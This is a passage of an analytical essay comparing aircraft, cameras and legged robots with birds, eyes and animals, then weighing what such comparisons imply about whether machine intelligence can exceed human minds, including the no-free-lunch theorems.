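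An aircraft's advantage is that its engine can use fuel faster than muscles can use fat, which holds about as much energy per kilogram. Tennekes (2009), in *The Simple Science of Flight*, puts the power of a flapping bird's muscles at about 20 watts per kilogram of body weight. A 747 at cruising speed needs about 136 watts of mechanical power per kilogram, so muscles could not keep it in the air even with unlimited food. In this case, the larger energy supply was of no use until someone had designed an engine that could use it quickly enough.

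The same limit on muscle power keeps flapping birds small. If one bird is an exact enlargement of another with twice the wingspan, it weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area, so each square metre of wing carries twice the weight. Lift rises with the square of speed, so the larger bird must fly about 40 per cent faster (a factor of √2). It also needs about 40 per cent more power per kilogram, but its muscles supply no more per kilogram than the smaller bird's. Tennekes notes that swans, geese and ducks don't grow much heavier than about 11 kilograms. The extinct *Argentavis* weighed about 70 kilograms, but it relied on soaring.

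Jet engines avoid this limit because they have hot, fast-spinning metal parts that no animal has evolved. According to *A Simple Approach to the Energy Cost of Flying*, from the University of British Columbia, better materials allowed hotter combustion, and engine efficiency rose from about 17 to 35 per cent in 50 years. Lift-to-drag ratios improved much less, because the shape of jet airliners has hardly changed since 1954. AI Impacts' figures imply a cost of transport of about 2.4 for the Wright Flyer of 1903, twice that of a budgerigar. A 747's is about 15 times lower than the Wright Flyer's.

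Rotating parts can help even when the available power stays the same. Scientific American's *A Classic Graphic Reveals Nature's Most Efficient Traveler* describes how a bicycle turns people, who are inefficient walkers, into some of the most efficient travellers on land. The rider's muscles are the same, but the wheels allow coasting and the frame supports the body. In the air, the human-powered Gossamer Albatross crossed the English Channel with a propeller and very large, light wings. Its cost of transport was about 0.3, close to what Tucker's formula gives for a flapping albatross, so engineers using muscles as the engine roughly matched the bird but did not beat it.

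Engineers also separated the jobs a bird does by flapping its wings, which are staying up, moving forwards and steering. Most aircraft have rigid wings for lift, engines for thrust and movable surfaces for control, so engineers can improve each one without spoiling the others. Flapping becomes impractical at very large wingspans because the forces on the moving parts grow too great. The largest aircraft therefore have far greater wingspans than any animal, but no aircraft is as small as the smallest beetles, whose wings span about a millimetre.

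Aircraft can fly faster at high altitude without using more energy per kilometre. At 12 kilometres, the air is about a quarter as dense as at sea level, so the same wings must move twice as fast to support the same weight, but the drag at the most efficient speed is unchanged. Runways also help, because they let an airliner have small wings and land at speeds that would kill a bird.

Aircraft still have to compromise. Concorde needed only small wings to fly at twice the speed of sound, but it had to carry large ones for the whole flight so that it could land on ordinary runways. Further gains in efficiency may be modest. MacKay estimates that two of the main proposals, a body that blends into the wings and a method of smoothing the airflow by suction, would cut the energy an airliner uses per tonne-kilometre by about 9 and 7.5 per cent respectively.

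### How good are the shapes of bird wings?

Comparing a bird with an aircraft doesn't show how close the bird is to the best wing that evolution could have produced. Walters, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical morphospace reveals mixed optimisation of the avian wing planform*, tested this by comparing real wings with possible ones. The team, led from the University of Bristol, traced the outlines of 1,139 fully spread bird wings from 36 of the 41 living orders. They described each outline mathematically and varied the numbers to produce an even grid of 506 shapes, reaching 20 per cent beyond the range found in nature. After removing 75 impossible shapes whose outlines crossed themselves, they scored the rest on four measures:

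- Aspect ratio, the square of the wing's length divided by its area. Long, thin wings make travel cheaper.
- Second moment of area, which is higher when more of the wing's area lies towards the tip. It stands for the ability to make tight turns.
- Pitch agility, the ease with which a wing becomes unstable as it tilts, which helps in sudden manoeuvres.
- Tip angle. Pointed tips reduce drag, while broad ones give more lift for a quick take-off.

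They then placed the real wings among the theoretical ones. No bird came close to the best aspect ratio. Albatrosses and other ocean soarers were the nearest, but on average they fell about 35 per cent short on the study's scale. Hummingbirds came within a few per cent of the best score for turning and agility combined. Birds that catch insects in the air were within about 10 per cent of the best on their own combination of measures. Penguins, whose wings work as flippers, also scored well for agility. Most perching birds, which include sparrows and thrushes, scored below the best on every measure and combination. In University of Bristol's *Most birds have not evolved optimal wing-shapes for flight, study finds*, Walters says that many birds can manage with wings that are only good enough.

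Insects show a similar pattern. Fadel, Milla Carmona and colleagues examined 298 forewings of bees, wasps, ants and sawflies and found that the wings cluster among shapes with only moderate performance (*Morphological constraints in hymenopteran forewings limit flight efficiency optimization*, 2025).

Most birds do not seem to be stuck at a local optimum in wing shape that their ancestors happened to reach. Walters and colleagues found that relatedness explains little of the variation in wing shape, and that distantly related birds have evolved similar wings. Earlier work had found a much stronger effect of ancestry, but in a far smaller sample. If the newer result is right, birds may lack a better wing outline because selection for one is weak or because other needs outweigh it.

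Even longer and thinner wings would let an albatross travel using less energy, but albatrosses already struggle to take off and land without wind, and they must land to breed. Suppose, using invented figures, that one wing shape gives a bird a 95 per cent chance of finding enough food at sea and a 50 per cent chance of managing its take-offs and landings. That bird does both about 48 per cent of the time. A bird whose wing shape gives it an 80 per cent chance of each does both 64 per cent of the time. Selection would favour the second shape even though it is worse for finding food, while an engineer whose aircraft could use a runway might prefer the first.

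To allow for such conflicts, Walters and colleagues ranked shapes by whether any other shape was better on one measure without being worse on another. When they combined all four measures this way, the top region contained more birds, and more kinds of bird, than the top region for any other test. This fits the idea that many wings are good compromises, but it is weak evidence because a shape is less likely to be beaten on every measure when there are more measures.

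The study also leaves out much of what makes a wing useful, because it scored only flat, fully spread outlines and ignored body size, wing movement and wing thickness. The separated feathers at a condor's wingtip reduce drag much as a longer wing would, but the measures probably underrate this benefit. A shortfall of 35 per cent does not mean that an albatross uses 35 per cent more energy than it needs to, because the scale compares outlines, not energy use in flight.

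## Cameras, sensors and running robots compared with animals

Bird wings fall well short of the best shape for energy-efficient travel, but some parts of animal eyes work about as well as physics allows. Light comes in particles called photons, and the best biological light detectors can respond to just one. Engineers therefore can't build a detector that responds to a fainter flash, although cameras can be better in other ways. Robots still run worse than animals, even though many of their parts are better.

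### Detecting a single photon

The retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, contains cones for daylight and colour, and rods for dim light. Recordings from the rods of toads and monkeys show that a rod can respond to one photon. Researchers disagree about whether a person can notice a single photon.

In *Direct detection of a single photon by humans* (2016), Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues tested three young men in a dark chamber. Each man heard two sounds 0.8 seconds apart and guessed which had come with a photon. In the 2,420 trials where the equipment had sent exactly one photon, the men were right 51.6 per cent of the time, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. When they felt confident, they were right 60 per cent of the time.

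The men would have scored near 50 per cent even if they had noticed every signal from the retina, because the eye loses most photons before a rod can absorb them. Tinsley and colleagues estimated that only about 6 per cent of the trials produced a signal. Noticing all of those and guessing in the other trials would have given a score of 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.5, or 53 per cent.

Kilpeläinen, Westö and colleagues (2024), in *Primate retina trades single-photon detection for high-fidelity contrast encoding*, reached the opposite conclusion. They recorded signals leaving the retinas of primates and tested five people on corresponding tasks. If the brain received a signal for every absorbed photon, people should find it easier to notice a faint flash in darkness than to tell which of two flashes is brighter when they differ by the same amount of light, but all five found the comparison easier. The recordings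 suggest this is because one of the retina's two main pathways passes on a signal only if at least two photons arrive within a pool of about 2,000 rods.

The same team was also repeating the 2016 experiment with more trials and had found no sign that people could detect single photons. *Alignment conditions of the human eye for few-photon vision experiments* (van der Reep and Löffler, 2025) treats the question as open, while *Introduction to Quantum Ophthalmology* (2026) still presents the earlier result as established. Kilpeläinen and colleagues have the stronger argument, because their model also explains how people perform with brighter flashes.

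Ignoring single photons can be useful, because rods sometimes give a false signal when heat disturbs their pigment. Suppose, using an invented figure, that a pool of rods averages 0.1 false signals in the time it takes to see a flash. At least one false signal will occur 9.5 per cent of the time, but two or more only 0.5 per cent, so requiring two signals cuts false alarms twentyfold. If a real flash produces four signals on average, the same rule lowers the chance of seeing it only from 98 to 91 per cent. Kilpeläinen and colleagues found that people come close to the physical limit when comparing dim flashes, so natural selection may have favoured that ability over seeing single photons.

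### What cameras do better

Eyes waste a lot of light. Manasseh, de Balthasar and colleagues (2013), in *Retinal and post-retinal contributions to the quantum efficiency of the human eye*, cite estimates that the eye uses 10 to 30 per cent of the photons that reach it, based on losses inside the eye, or only 3 to 6 per cent, based on what people report seeing.

The best artificial light detectors are extremely thin superconducting wires, in which a single photon briefly disturbs the current. *Detecting Infrared Single Photons with Near-Unity System Detection Efficiency* (Chang, Los and colleagues, 2020) reports detectors that register 94 to 99.5 per cent of photons. *Detecting single infrared photons toward optimal system detection efficiency* (2020) describes another design that reached 98 per cent. A 98 per cent detector registers 3 to 10 times the share of photons that the eye uses, and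 later detectors can improve on that by at most about 2 per cent.

These detectors have drawbacks that would make them unusable in an animal. The 98 per cent detector works at 0.8 kelvin, less than a degree above absolute zero. Manufacturing is also unreliable. Of 45 detectors from one production run, tested at 2.1 kelvin, only 36 per cent were more than 90 per cent efficient.

People see wavelengths from about 400 to 760 nanometres, according to *Retinogenesis of the Human Fetal Retina*. The superconducting detectors work at about 1,300 to 1,600 nanometres, in the infrared, and other instruments detect everything from gamma rays to radio waves. The longer infrared wavelengths would be of little use to a warm-blooded animal, because its own eye would glow at those wavelengths and drown out the image. Engineers can reduce this glow in a camera by cooling it.

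Cameras are also much faster than eyes. In bright light, most people stop noticing flicker at around 60 flashes a second, while specialised cameras can record more than a million frames a second. High-speed cameras need very bright scenes, however, because a frame lasting a millionth of a second collects only one 300,000th of the light that arrives in 0.3 seconds, which is about how long the eye adds up photons in dim light.

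Magnification depends largely on size. Light spreads out slightly when it passes through an opening, so the smallest angle that a perfect lens or mirror can resolve is about

1.22 × wavelength / width of the opening

A fully open human pupil is about 8 millimetres wide. A telescope with an 8-metre mirror is 1,000 times wider, so it can in principle resolve details 1,000 times finer, and it collects a million times as much light. In practice, moving air blurs the view from the ground, and the eye's lens is too imperfect to reach its theoretical resolution with the pupil wide open. But most of the telescope's advantage comes from its size, and no design could achieve that advantage in an instrument as small as an eye.

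| Measure | Human eye | Artificial detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest photons detected | 1 in a rod, probably 2 or more for a person to notice | 1 |
| Share of photons used | 10 to 30 per cent | up to 98 or 99 per cent |
| Wavelengths | 400 to 760 nanometres | gamma rays to radio waves, using different instruments |
| Images per second | about 60 | more than a million |
| Width of the opening | 8 millimetres | 8 metres or more |

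### The backwards retina

In vertebrates, the light-sensitive ends of the rods and cones face the back of the eye. Light has to pass through several layers of nerve cells and fibres to reach them, and the fibres leave through a hole in the retina, which creates a blind spot. Squid and octopuses evolved a similar eye separately. *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system* reports that light reaches the photoreceptors directly in their eyes. The vertebrate retina is therefore a popular example of a local optimum. Turning it round would require many coordinated changes, and a half-turned retina would probably be worse than either arrangement.

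Evolution has reduced the harm this layout does. In the fovea, the small area that people use for sharp vision, the inner layers are pushed aside, so nothing covers the cones. Elsewhere, long cells called Müller cells run through the whole thickness of the retina. Franze, Grosche and colleagues (2007), in *Müller cells are living optical fibers in the vertebrate retina*, held single Müller cells between two glass fibres and shone light through them. The cells kept the beam from spreading. When the fibres were out of line, up to nine times as much light crossed the gap with a cell in place as without one.

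In *Müller cells separate between wavelengths to improve day vision with minimal effect*, Labin, Safuri and colleagues then modelled how light travels through the human retina. They calculated that Müller cells increase the light absorbed by red- and green-sensitive cones about 7.5-fold and reduce the light absorbed by rods by only about 20 per cent. In guinea pig retinas, measurements broadly agreed with a similar model, and at least 89 per cent of cones lined up with a Müller cell.

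In Scientific American's *The Purpose of Our Eyes' Strange Wiring Is Unveiled*, Erez Ribak, one of the researchers, concludes that the retina "has been optimised" for colour vision by day and sensitivity at night. He notes that all vertebrates have this layout and takes this as a sign of evolutionary stability, but a local optimum would be just as stable. The 7.5-fold gain is also relative to unguided light in the same retina, not to a forward-facing retina. Müller cells concentrate light by collecting it from a wider area, and a forward-facing retina could in principle have light-collecting cells too.

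In mice, some of the harm remains. In *Rod nuclear architecture determines contrast transmission of the retina and behavioral sensitivity in mice*, Subramanian, Weigert and colleagues (2019) projected striped patterns through fresh retinas. Retinas from mutant mice without rods and cones let through 49 per cent more image detail, because the nuclei of these cells normally lie in the path of the light and scatter it. As a mouse grows up, the dense DNA in each rod nucleus gathers into a single clump, which scatters less. In dim light, normal mice were 18 to 27 per cent more sensitive to contrast than mice in which the researchers had blocked this change. Even so, a normal retina let through only about 74 per cent of the light.

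The vertebrate layout may have its own advantages, since the vertebrate retina processes images before sending them to the brain, while the squid's processes them much less. *A possible origin of the inverted vertebrate retina revealed by physical modeling* (Oomens, 2024) explores whether the layout was an unavoidable result of how the eye first formed. That would explain its origin but would not make it the best design. The retina is good evidence that evolution can get stuck with an awkward layout, but much weaker evidence that a better one would bring large gains, because selection has already removed much of the harm the existing layout would cause.

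Camera makers had a similar problem and solved it with a new design. In most early digital camera chips, metal wiring lay in front of the light-sensitive layer and blocked some of the light. Manufacturers learned to turn the chip over and thin it so that light enters from the back, and they did not need each intermediate design to take usable photographs. Many phones now use these chips.

### Hearing, touch and smell

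Ears are also very sensitive. Some insect sensors respond to movements about the size of a protein, and the hair cells in a mammal's inner ear respond to even smaller ones. Artificial strain gauges, which measure how much a material stretches, can be many orders of magnitude more sensitive than biological ones. Instruments also cover a wider range of pitch. People can hear up to about 20,000 vibrations a second, while medical ultrasound scanners detect several million.

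Animals have far more touch sensors than robots. A person has roughly 200,000 touch receptors and 50,000 receptors that detect stretching, whereas a robot usually has a handful of sensors. A single artificial sensor may be better than any of a person's, but a sensor in the ankle can't detect a pebble under one toe. With so many receptors, an animal can also lose some without much harm. The main difficulty for engineers is fitting, wiring and powering so many sensors in a moving body.

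Animals also still lead in practical work that relies on smell. Laboratory instruments can identify minute traces of many chemicals, but police forces still use dogs to find drugs and explosives. A dog can pick out a faint smell among many others and follow it to its source while walking through a crowded station. This ability depends on the dog's nose, brain and legs together, so comparing sensitivity alone misses much of it.

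### From images to understanding

Even a camera that catches every photon only records an image, which software must then interpret. Interpretation was long the weak part of machine vision, and it improved mainly because of better software and more training data rather than better cameras. In the ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses to identify the main object in a photograph from 1,000 categories. One trained person missed the right answer about 5 per cent of the time, and by 2015 the best program missed it less than 4 per cent of the time. However, the categories included more than a hundred breeds of dog, so part of the program's lead came from telling breeds apart rather than from interpreting scenes better.

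By 2025 Waymo's driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities. Besides cameras, they use laser scanners and radar, which measure distances that a human driver has to judge by eye. The taxis therefore show what better sensors and good software can do together, but not whether a computer sees as well as a person given the same image. General-purpose AI models could by then describe photographs in detail, but they still made mistakes that few adults would make, such as miscounting overlapping shapes.

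### The parts of a runner

Running requires power, a strong body and quick control as well as good senses. *Why animals can outrun robots* (Burden, Libby and colleagues, 2024) compares legged robots with animals in each of these respects. It first establishes that animals run better overall, based on range, agility and robustness, which is the ability to keep going when the ground or the runner's own body changes.

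A robot called Ranger set a record for range by walking 65 kilometres in 31 hours on one battery charge. It used half as much energy per kilogram per kilometre as a walking person. But it walked on a smooth track, and a small stone could have tripped it. Exceptional athletes run hundreds of kilometres over rough ground in a few days, though they eat on the way.

Some robots run nearly as fast as animals on flat ground but fall behind on sand, mud or rubble. CU Boulder's *Robots can’t outrun animals (yet). A new study explores why* describes HAMR-Jr, a robot that fits on a penny and, relative to its size, runs as fast as a cheetah. It moves poorly sideways and over bumps, while a cockroach can run over gravel, climb walls and squeeze through cracks. Animals also cope with changes that would disable a robot. A horse's weight increases twentyfold as it grows up, and many insects can shed a leg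 to escape a predator and keep running.

Burden and colleagues then compared the parts, expecting to find out why.

| Part | Where engineering leads | Where animals lead |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Batteries deliver up to ten times as much power per kilogram | Fat supplies over twice as much usable energy per kilogram as petrol and 50 times as much as a battery |
| Frame | Carbon fibre is 3 to 5 times as stiff as bone for its density and about ten times as strong | Bone has a fine structure that stops cracks from spreading |
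| Movement | Motors have at least ten times the peak power of muscle per kilogram | Muscle produces 2 to 5 times as much turning force per kilogram as a motor without gears |
| Sensing | Strain gauges detect much smaller changes | Animals have far more sensors, spread through the body |
| Control | Network cables carry signals at least 1,000 times more quickly than nerves | Brains have far more neurons and connections than artificial networks built from similar units |

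Several of the animals' advantages are smaller than they look. Fat stores about 50 times as much energy per kilogram as a battery, but most muscle turns only about 30 per cent of the energy it receives into movement, while motors can turn more than 90 per cent. A kilogram of fat therefore produces about 17 times as much movement as a kilogram of battery. Gears can give robots the size of vertebrates as much turning force as animals, but not robots the size of insects. At that size, living parts generally do better.

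Nerve delay is a serious handicap for animals. At 75 metres a second, a signal takes about 27 thousandths of a second to travel a metre from the foot and back. A sprinter's foot is on the ground for only about a tenth of a second, so more than a quarter of that time passes before the runner can react, even if the spinal cord and muscles respond instantly. Animals compensate partly by prediction. Robots have almost no such delay, but they still stumble more than animals do.

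Neuron counts are a poor guide to how much brain an animal needs to run. In *Why can animals outrun robots?*, Burden describes a tiny parasitic wasp that loses more than 7,000 of its roughly 7,400 neurons as it matures. With fewer than 400 left, it can still fly, feed and find a host for its eggs.

### Why the better parts did not make a better runner

To test whether the remaining weaknesses explain the gap between robots and animals, Burden and colleagues imagined a cyborg made from the best parts of both. It would run on fat and have carbon-fibre bones, real muscles, sensors all over its body, fast cables and an enormous brain. They suspect that engineers still couldn't make it run like an animal. Engineers can already simulate robots with unbreakable frames, ideal motors and perfect knowledge of their surroundings, but Burden and colleagues doubt that even these would match real animals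 in agility or robustness. They conclude that animals outperform robots mainly because an animal's parts work together better.

This conclusion rests on judgement as much as measurement. The review compares representative animals and machines because there was no principled way to average such different ones, and nobody has built the cyborg. Burden accepts that fat would explain most of the difference in a contest to travel as far as possible without refuelling. The comparison of control systems covers the speed of cables and the number of neurons, but not the quality of the instructions that a brain or computer sends to the legs. Some of what the review attributes to poor integration may therefore be due to a lack of skill, which better learning methods could fix without any change to the body.

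Burden and colleagues list four obstacles to making the parts work together. Engineers lack good measures of agility and robustness, so they can't systematically improve them. Improving one part can make another worse. For example, a robot built for forward speed may turn badly. Parts can also behave unexpectedly when combined, for better or worse, and engineers can only find out how by combining them. Finally, there are far too many combinations to test. With 20 design choices and ten options for each, there are 10²⁰ possible robots, and testing them all at a million per second would take about three million years.

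"Why animals can outrun robots" suggests building robots from small groups of parts that engineers can perfect separately. One group combines a motor with a spring and a force sensor, which lets a joint push hard but give way when something hits it. Animal muscles combine even more functions. A thigh muscle releases energy from food, moves the leg and contains nerve endings that sense stretch. CLARI, a small robot from Kaushik Jayaram's laboratory at the University of Colorado Boulder, has a motor, sensors and control circuits in each leg.

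Running doesn't fit the argument from evolutionary constraints well. Robots don't have to grow from a single cell, heal themselves or reproduce, and their parts are mostly as good as an animal's or better. Removing those constraints was not enough to make robots run better than animals, because engineers had not yet found a design that made good use of the freedom.

### How quickly robots could catch up

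Burden and colleagues nevertheless expect legged robots to outrun animals one day. Animals have had between a thousand and ten million times as many generations as robots to improve, but engineers can test designs that would not survive in the wild. They can also copy an improvement from one robot to another, while an improvement in a cockroach's leg cannot pass to a cheetah.

Robots can also share experience. An adult who takes 10,000 steps a day takes about 110 million in 30 years. A thousand simulated robots, each taking two steps a second, would take that many in about 15 hours, and every robot with the same body could use what they learned. But simulated ground is simpler than real ground, so a robot that runs well in simulation may fall over outdoors. Burden and colleagues think better simulations of sand, mud and loose stones are among the advances that could help most.

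In April 2025, Beijing held a half-marathon in which humanoid robots ran on a separate track beside thousands of people. The winning robot, Tiangong Ultra, covered the 21 kilometres in about 2 hours 40 minutes, while the fastest man took just over an hour. The robot's team changed its batteries three times, an example of Burden's point that fat's advantage disappears if a robot can refuel on the way. Finishing was a large advance on Ranger's slow walk, but a road race tests speed and range much more than the ability to cross rough ground, where animals' lead was greatest.

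## What engineering comparisons can show about minds

Comparing aircraft to birds, cameras to eyes, and robots to animals gives us evidence about minds only if whatever let engineers beat evolution also helps with thinking. Airliners are faster than albatrosses mostly because they burn more fuel for their weight, and legged robots still run worse than animals although many of their parts are better. We can't apply either result to intelligence without knowing what caused it.

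### When a designer should beat evolution

The debate over Jacob Cannell's calculation of the brain's efficiency produced a useful list of reasons. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher who took part, was willing to suppose that brains are efficient given the constraints on them. But if even one constraint holds brains back severely and engineers can easily escape it, he argued, machines could still do much better. He would expect a designer to beat evolution in four situations:

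- The trait is recent, so selection has had little time to improve it.
- A much better design exists, but evolution could reach it only through large, coordinated changes.
- The environment has changed. Energy, for example, used to be scarce and is now plentiful.
- The structural requirements have changed. A designer doesn't have to make everything from cells or fit it through a birth canal.

The list resembles Bostrom and Sandberg's in *The Wisdom of Nature*, but Wentworth applies it to machines.

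Wentworth's example of a recent trait is Broca's area, a part of the brain important for speech. Writing is a clearer example, because it is only about 5,000 years (200 generations) old, too recent for brains to have adapted to it much. Cannell disagreed with the point about recent traits more than with any other. He regards the human brain as an ordinary primate brain with more neurons and a longer childhood, and attributes the rest of the difference to language. On that view, evolution had hardly anything new to perfect. This is a good reply about the general ability to learn, which selection has had tens of millions of years to improve, but a poor one about science, which is even more recent than writing.

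Designs very unlike the brain can be far better at some kinds of thinking, such as arithmetic. A phone can multiply billions of pairs of numbers a second without a mistake, and no series of small, useful changes to a nervous system leads to a digital chip. Nobody has shown that such designs would also be far better at judgement or invention. Cannell doubts that a different overall layout would help much, because the brain works out most of its detailed wiring as it learns, so the starting plan matters less.

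Wentworth suggests that selection didn't strongly favour abilities that work everywhere, because ancestral environments usually changed slowly. He mentions the *Sphex* wasp, which leaves its paralysed prey outside its burrow while it checks inside for trouble. In the standard account, if an experimenter moves the prey a few centimetres, the wasp drags it back and checks the burrow again, and may do so dozens of times. Some wasps stop repeating the routine much sooner. AI developers, by contrast, can select for flexibility directly.

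People are much more flexible than wasps, however, so evolution may already have given us a good deal of generality. *General Evolvable Brains* compares brains with skeletons, which have no spare bones for new uses. Generality takes extra resources, so it doesn't evolve where the environment is predictable enough to make it unnecessary. The surprising flexibility of human brains therefore suggests that our ancestors were an exception, for whom generality was worth the resources.

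The best illustration of changed structural requirements is a living brain without a body. In the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, Steven Byrnes imagines warehouses of living brains in vats, each much larger than a person could carry and cooled by liquid at 1°C. He expects them to be smarter than ours even if no neuron could be more efficient. Cannell replies that they would take too long to train. Elsewhere he argues that whales and elephants could carry far larger brains than ours, but that their neuron counts levelled off at roughly the same order of magnitude as ours. This weakens the case that larger brains would be smarter, though whales may have had little use for more intelligence.

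Wentworth thinks that changes in environment and structure matter by far the most. Cannell agrees that technology has an advantage, but describes it more narrowly. Living things have to build themselves from common materials nearby, while a chip factory depends on rare elements, extreme temperatures and a worldwide supply chain. In his view, this difference mostly lets technology use a lot of energy in a small space, which is good for engines and fast processors. His view fits the flight figures well. For minds, it would mean that the main advantage of machines is speed.

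### From the brain's hardware to its software

Cannell also expects the brain's learning methods to be good if its physical parts are close to the best possible, because evolution shaped its wiring and learning methods over the same period as those parts.

Critics replied that people differ greatly in ability while their brains use similar amounts of energy, so most people's mental "software" can't be close to the best. Cannell attributes the differences to small variations in hardware that build up over a lifetime, and to different experiences. He could be right about that, but his inference has another weakness. Synapses and ion channels do much the same job in a fish as in a person, so selection has refined them for hundreds of millions of years, but it has had far less time to work on abstract reasoning.

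A critic also asked why, if enlarging an ape's brain led to language, enlarging it further wouldn't lead to something equally important. Cannell answers that language changed where knowledge comes from. A chimpanzee learns mainly from its own life, which he puts at about 10⁸ seconds of experience. A person has about 10⁹ seconds, but much of that experience is a summary of what other people have learned, so the supply of useful experience grows with the population. He expects larger brains to bring new skills, but not another change of that kind.

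That is a reasonable guess about biological brains. It is less convincing for machines, because copies of an AI can pool what they have learned without putting it into words. Nobody knows whether such pooling would be as big a change as language was.

### Could people already be near the maximum?

In a 2017 essay, Kevin Kelly argues that reason must have a limit somewhere, and that people tend to assume it is as far above them as they are above ants. He puts the burden of proof on those who make this assumption, asking, "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?" The passage is reproduced in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*.

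Kelly offers little evidence that human intelligence is the limit, and it would be a coincidence if it were. Limits are often far beyond what any living thing has reached. Light, for example, travels about ten million times faster than a cheetah. A reader of Erik Hoel's reply to the debate pointed out that the speed of light limits every vehicle, yet machines can still be very fast by human standards. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, another response to Kelly, finds his case unconvincing and says machine intelligence will almost certainly surpass ours.

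Kelly's stronger point is that generality involves a trade-off. He compares a general mind to a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs but none very well. In The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel developed this into an argument against superintelligence. He considers an organism fitter than every other in every environment. It would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria at deep-sea vents, multiply faster than any microbe and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel writes that we can define such a creature but that it could not exist. He thinks the same of a single mind that plays perfect Go, bluffs at poker, factors huge numbers and tells a funny story. In his view, specialists would outcompete any mind that did fairly well at everything.

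Hoel's practical evidence was a study by Julian Togelius, who designs AIs that play computer games. No program in the study did well across a range of fairly similar games. In a later note, Hoel acknowledges that single AI systems now do very well on many tasks. He expects AI as general as a human within his lifetime, but still thinks that true superintelligence is impossible.

The superorganism shows that no mind can be the best at everything, but the argument from evolutionary constraints requires much less. A machine could do worse than a specialist program at every task and still do better than people at all of them. Specialist programs also run on computers, so their better results are evidence that machines can exceed human performance.

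### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Hoel supports his view with the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s. Their best-known theorem concerns search. Suppose that f gives a score to each of a finite number of options, and that an algorithm tries m different options in search of a high score. For any two algorithms a and b, and any list of scores d,

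Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

where each sum runs over every possible f, and P is the probability that the algorithm finds exactly the scores in d. If every f counts equally, then no algorithm is better than any other, including one that picks options at random.

A similar theorem holds for prediction. One example is guessing the last digit of a four-digit sequence of 0s and 1s from the first three. Of the 16 possible sequences, four repeat a pattern of one or two digits: 0000, 1111, 0101 and 1010.

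| Rule for guessing the fourth digit | Correct among all 16 sequences | Correct among the 4 that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the second digit | 8 | 4 |
| Opposite of the second digit | 8 | 0 |
| Same as the third digit | 8 | 2 |
| Always 1 | 8 | 2 |

Every rule is right half the time on average across all the sequences. But if the world contains only repeating patterns, one rule is perfect and another is useless.

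AISafety.info's *What are the no free lunch theorems* points out that the result holds only over the entire set of possible sequences. Almost all of these are noise. Of all sequences of 1,000 binary digits, fewer than one in 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) has a description more than 100 digits shorter than itself. A learner's success on orderly problems can therefore be offset by failures on disorderly ones that it will never meet.

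François Chollet, an AI researcher, cited the theorem as proof that general intelligence doesn't exist. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) responds that human brains work much better than those of other primates in many very different settings, including many that never affected our evolution. Astronauts could still think on the Moon, because the past is a guide to the future there too. In a universe where it wasn't, people and everything else would do badly. If the theorem ruled out minds more generally capable than ours, it would also rule out minds more generally capable than a lizard's.

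Hoel concedes that the theorems cover all possibilities, regardless of how likely each one is. He relies instead on a looser "No Free Lunch principle", under which a gain in one area usually means a loss in another. But this principle is unproven, and it doesn't determine how large the loss must be.

Hoel discusses a definition of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter that adds up an agent's performance on every problem, weighting each problem by 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A problem that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. With unequal weights like these, the no-free-lunch result no longer holds, and some agents score higher than others. Hoel objects that people would still score low, because we are bad at most possible problems, such as spotting two pixels of the same colour on a screen. If he is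 right, there is a lot of room to score higher than people do on this measure, though much of it is on problems that few people care about.

A stronger theorem could still be a problem. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* calls the existing theorems uninteresting because we need minds that work well in most environments, not all of them. But it also suggests that generalising may be very hard for some deeper reason. No one has proved a theorem showing this.

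Other results do set limits, and the lecture notes *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization* cover two of them. Some processes have no shortcut, so the only way to learn their outcome is to work through every step. Learning a pattern of complexity d with an error rate of at most ε may also take a number of examples roughly proportional to d/ε, so halving the error rate takes twice as many. Both limits apply to people and machines, but neither implies that human ability is the maximum. A machine can work through the steps faster and study more examples, but when the examples run out or the outcome is mostly chance, even a perfect mind may do little better than a good human expert.

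### Do human abilities trade off against each other?

People who are good at mathematics tend to be good with words too, which we might not expect if strength in one ability had to weaken another. Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and psychologists have since found positive correlations among nearly all mental tests. *Organic lunches* uses these correlations to argue against Hoel. It also mentions savants, people with one extraordinary ability. Many savants have serious difficulties in other areas, but some have few, which would be surprising if the trade-off were unavoidable.

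The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose that every person has a mental budget B to divide between two abilities, so that one ability is B/2 + t and the other is B/2 − t. At any given budget, each point gained on one is a point lost on the other. If B/2 varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 and t varies independently with a standard deviation of 5, the correlation between the abilities is

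(10² − 5²) / (10² + 5²) = 0.6

Although the trade-off is total, the two abilities have a strong positive correlation because people differ more in the size of their budgets than in how they divide them. Good health or few harmful mutations might enlarge a person's whole budget. The correlations therefore don't refute Hoel's principle. But in the same model, a machine with a larger budget can be better than a person at both abilities, so the principle doesn't guarantee that humans will remain superior.

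*Organic lunches* argues that machines can also use their resources better. Brains have to regulate a body, keep working despite chemical noise and maintain good relations with other people, and a machine built for science could drop much of this. People also have to share ideas through language, which is slow and vague, and many spend years learning the same things. Parts of a machine could exchange information directly. A machine might even avoid some trade-offs by switching between ways of thinking, while a person whose excellent memory hinders creativity can't temporarily weaken it.

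How much a machine would gain from these savings depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose half the brain does work that a machine could drop, and the machine used all of that capacity for reasoning instead. This would double the part that reasons, but in the simple model in the first section, doubling adds only about a tenth to the benefit. Even if nine tenths of the brain did such work, the gain would be a third. Better communication and switching could be worth more, but we have no comparable way to estimate them.

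### Kokotajlo's comparison with early aviation

Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* that the brain's impressive features, such as its ability to learn from few examples, are almost no evidence that human-level AI is far off. Some sceptics infer from such features that it must be. When Kokotajlo wrote, the largest artificial neural network was about a thousandth the size of a human brain.

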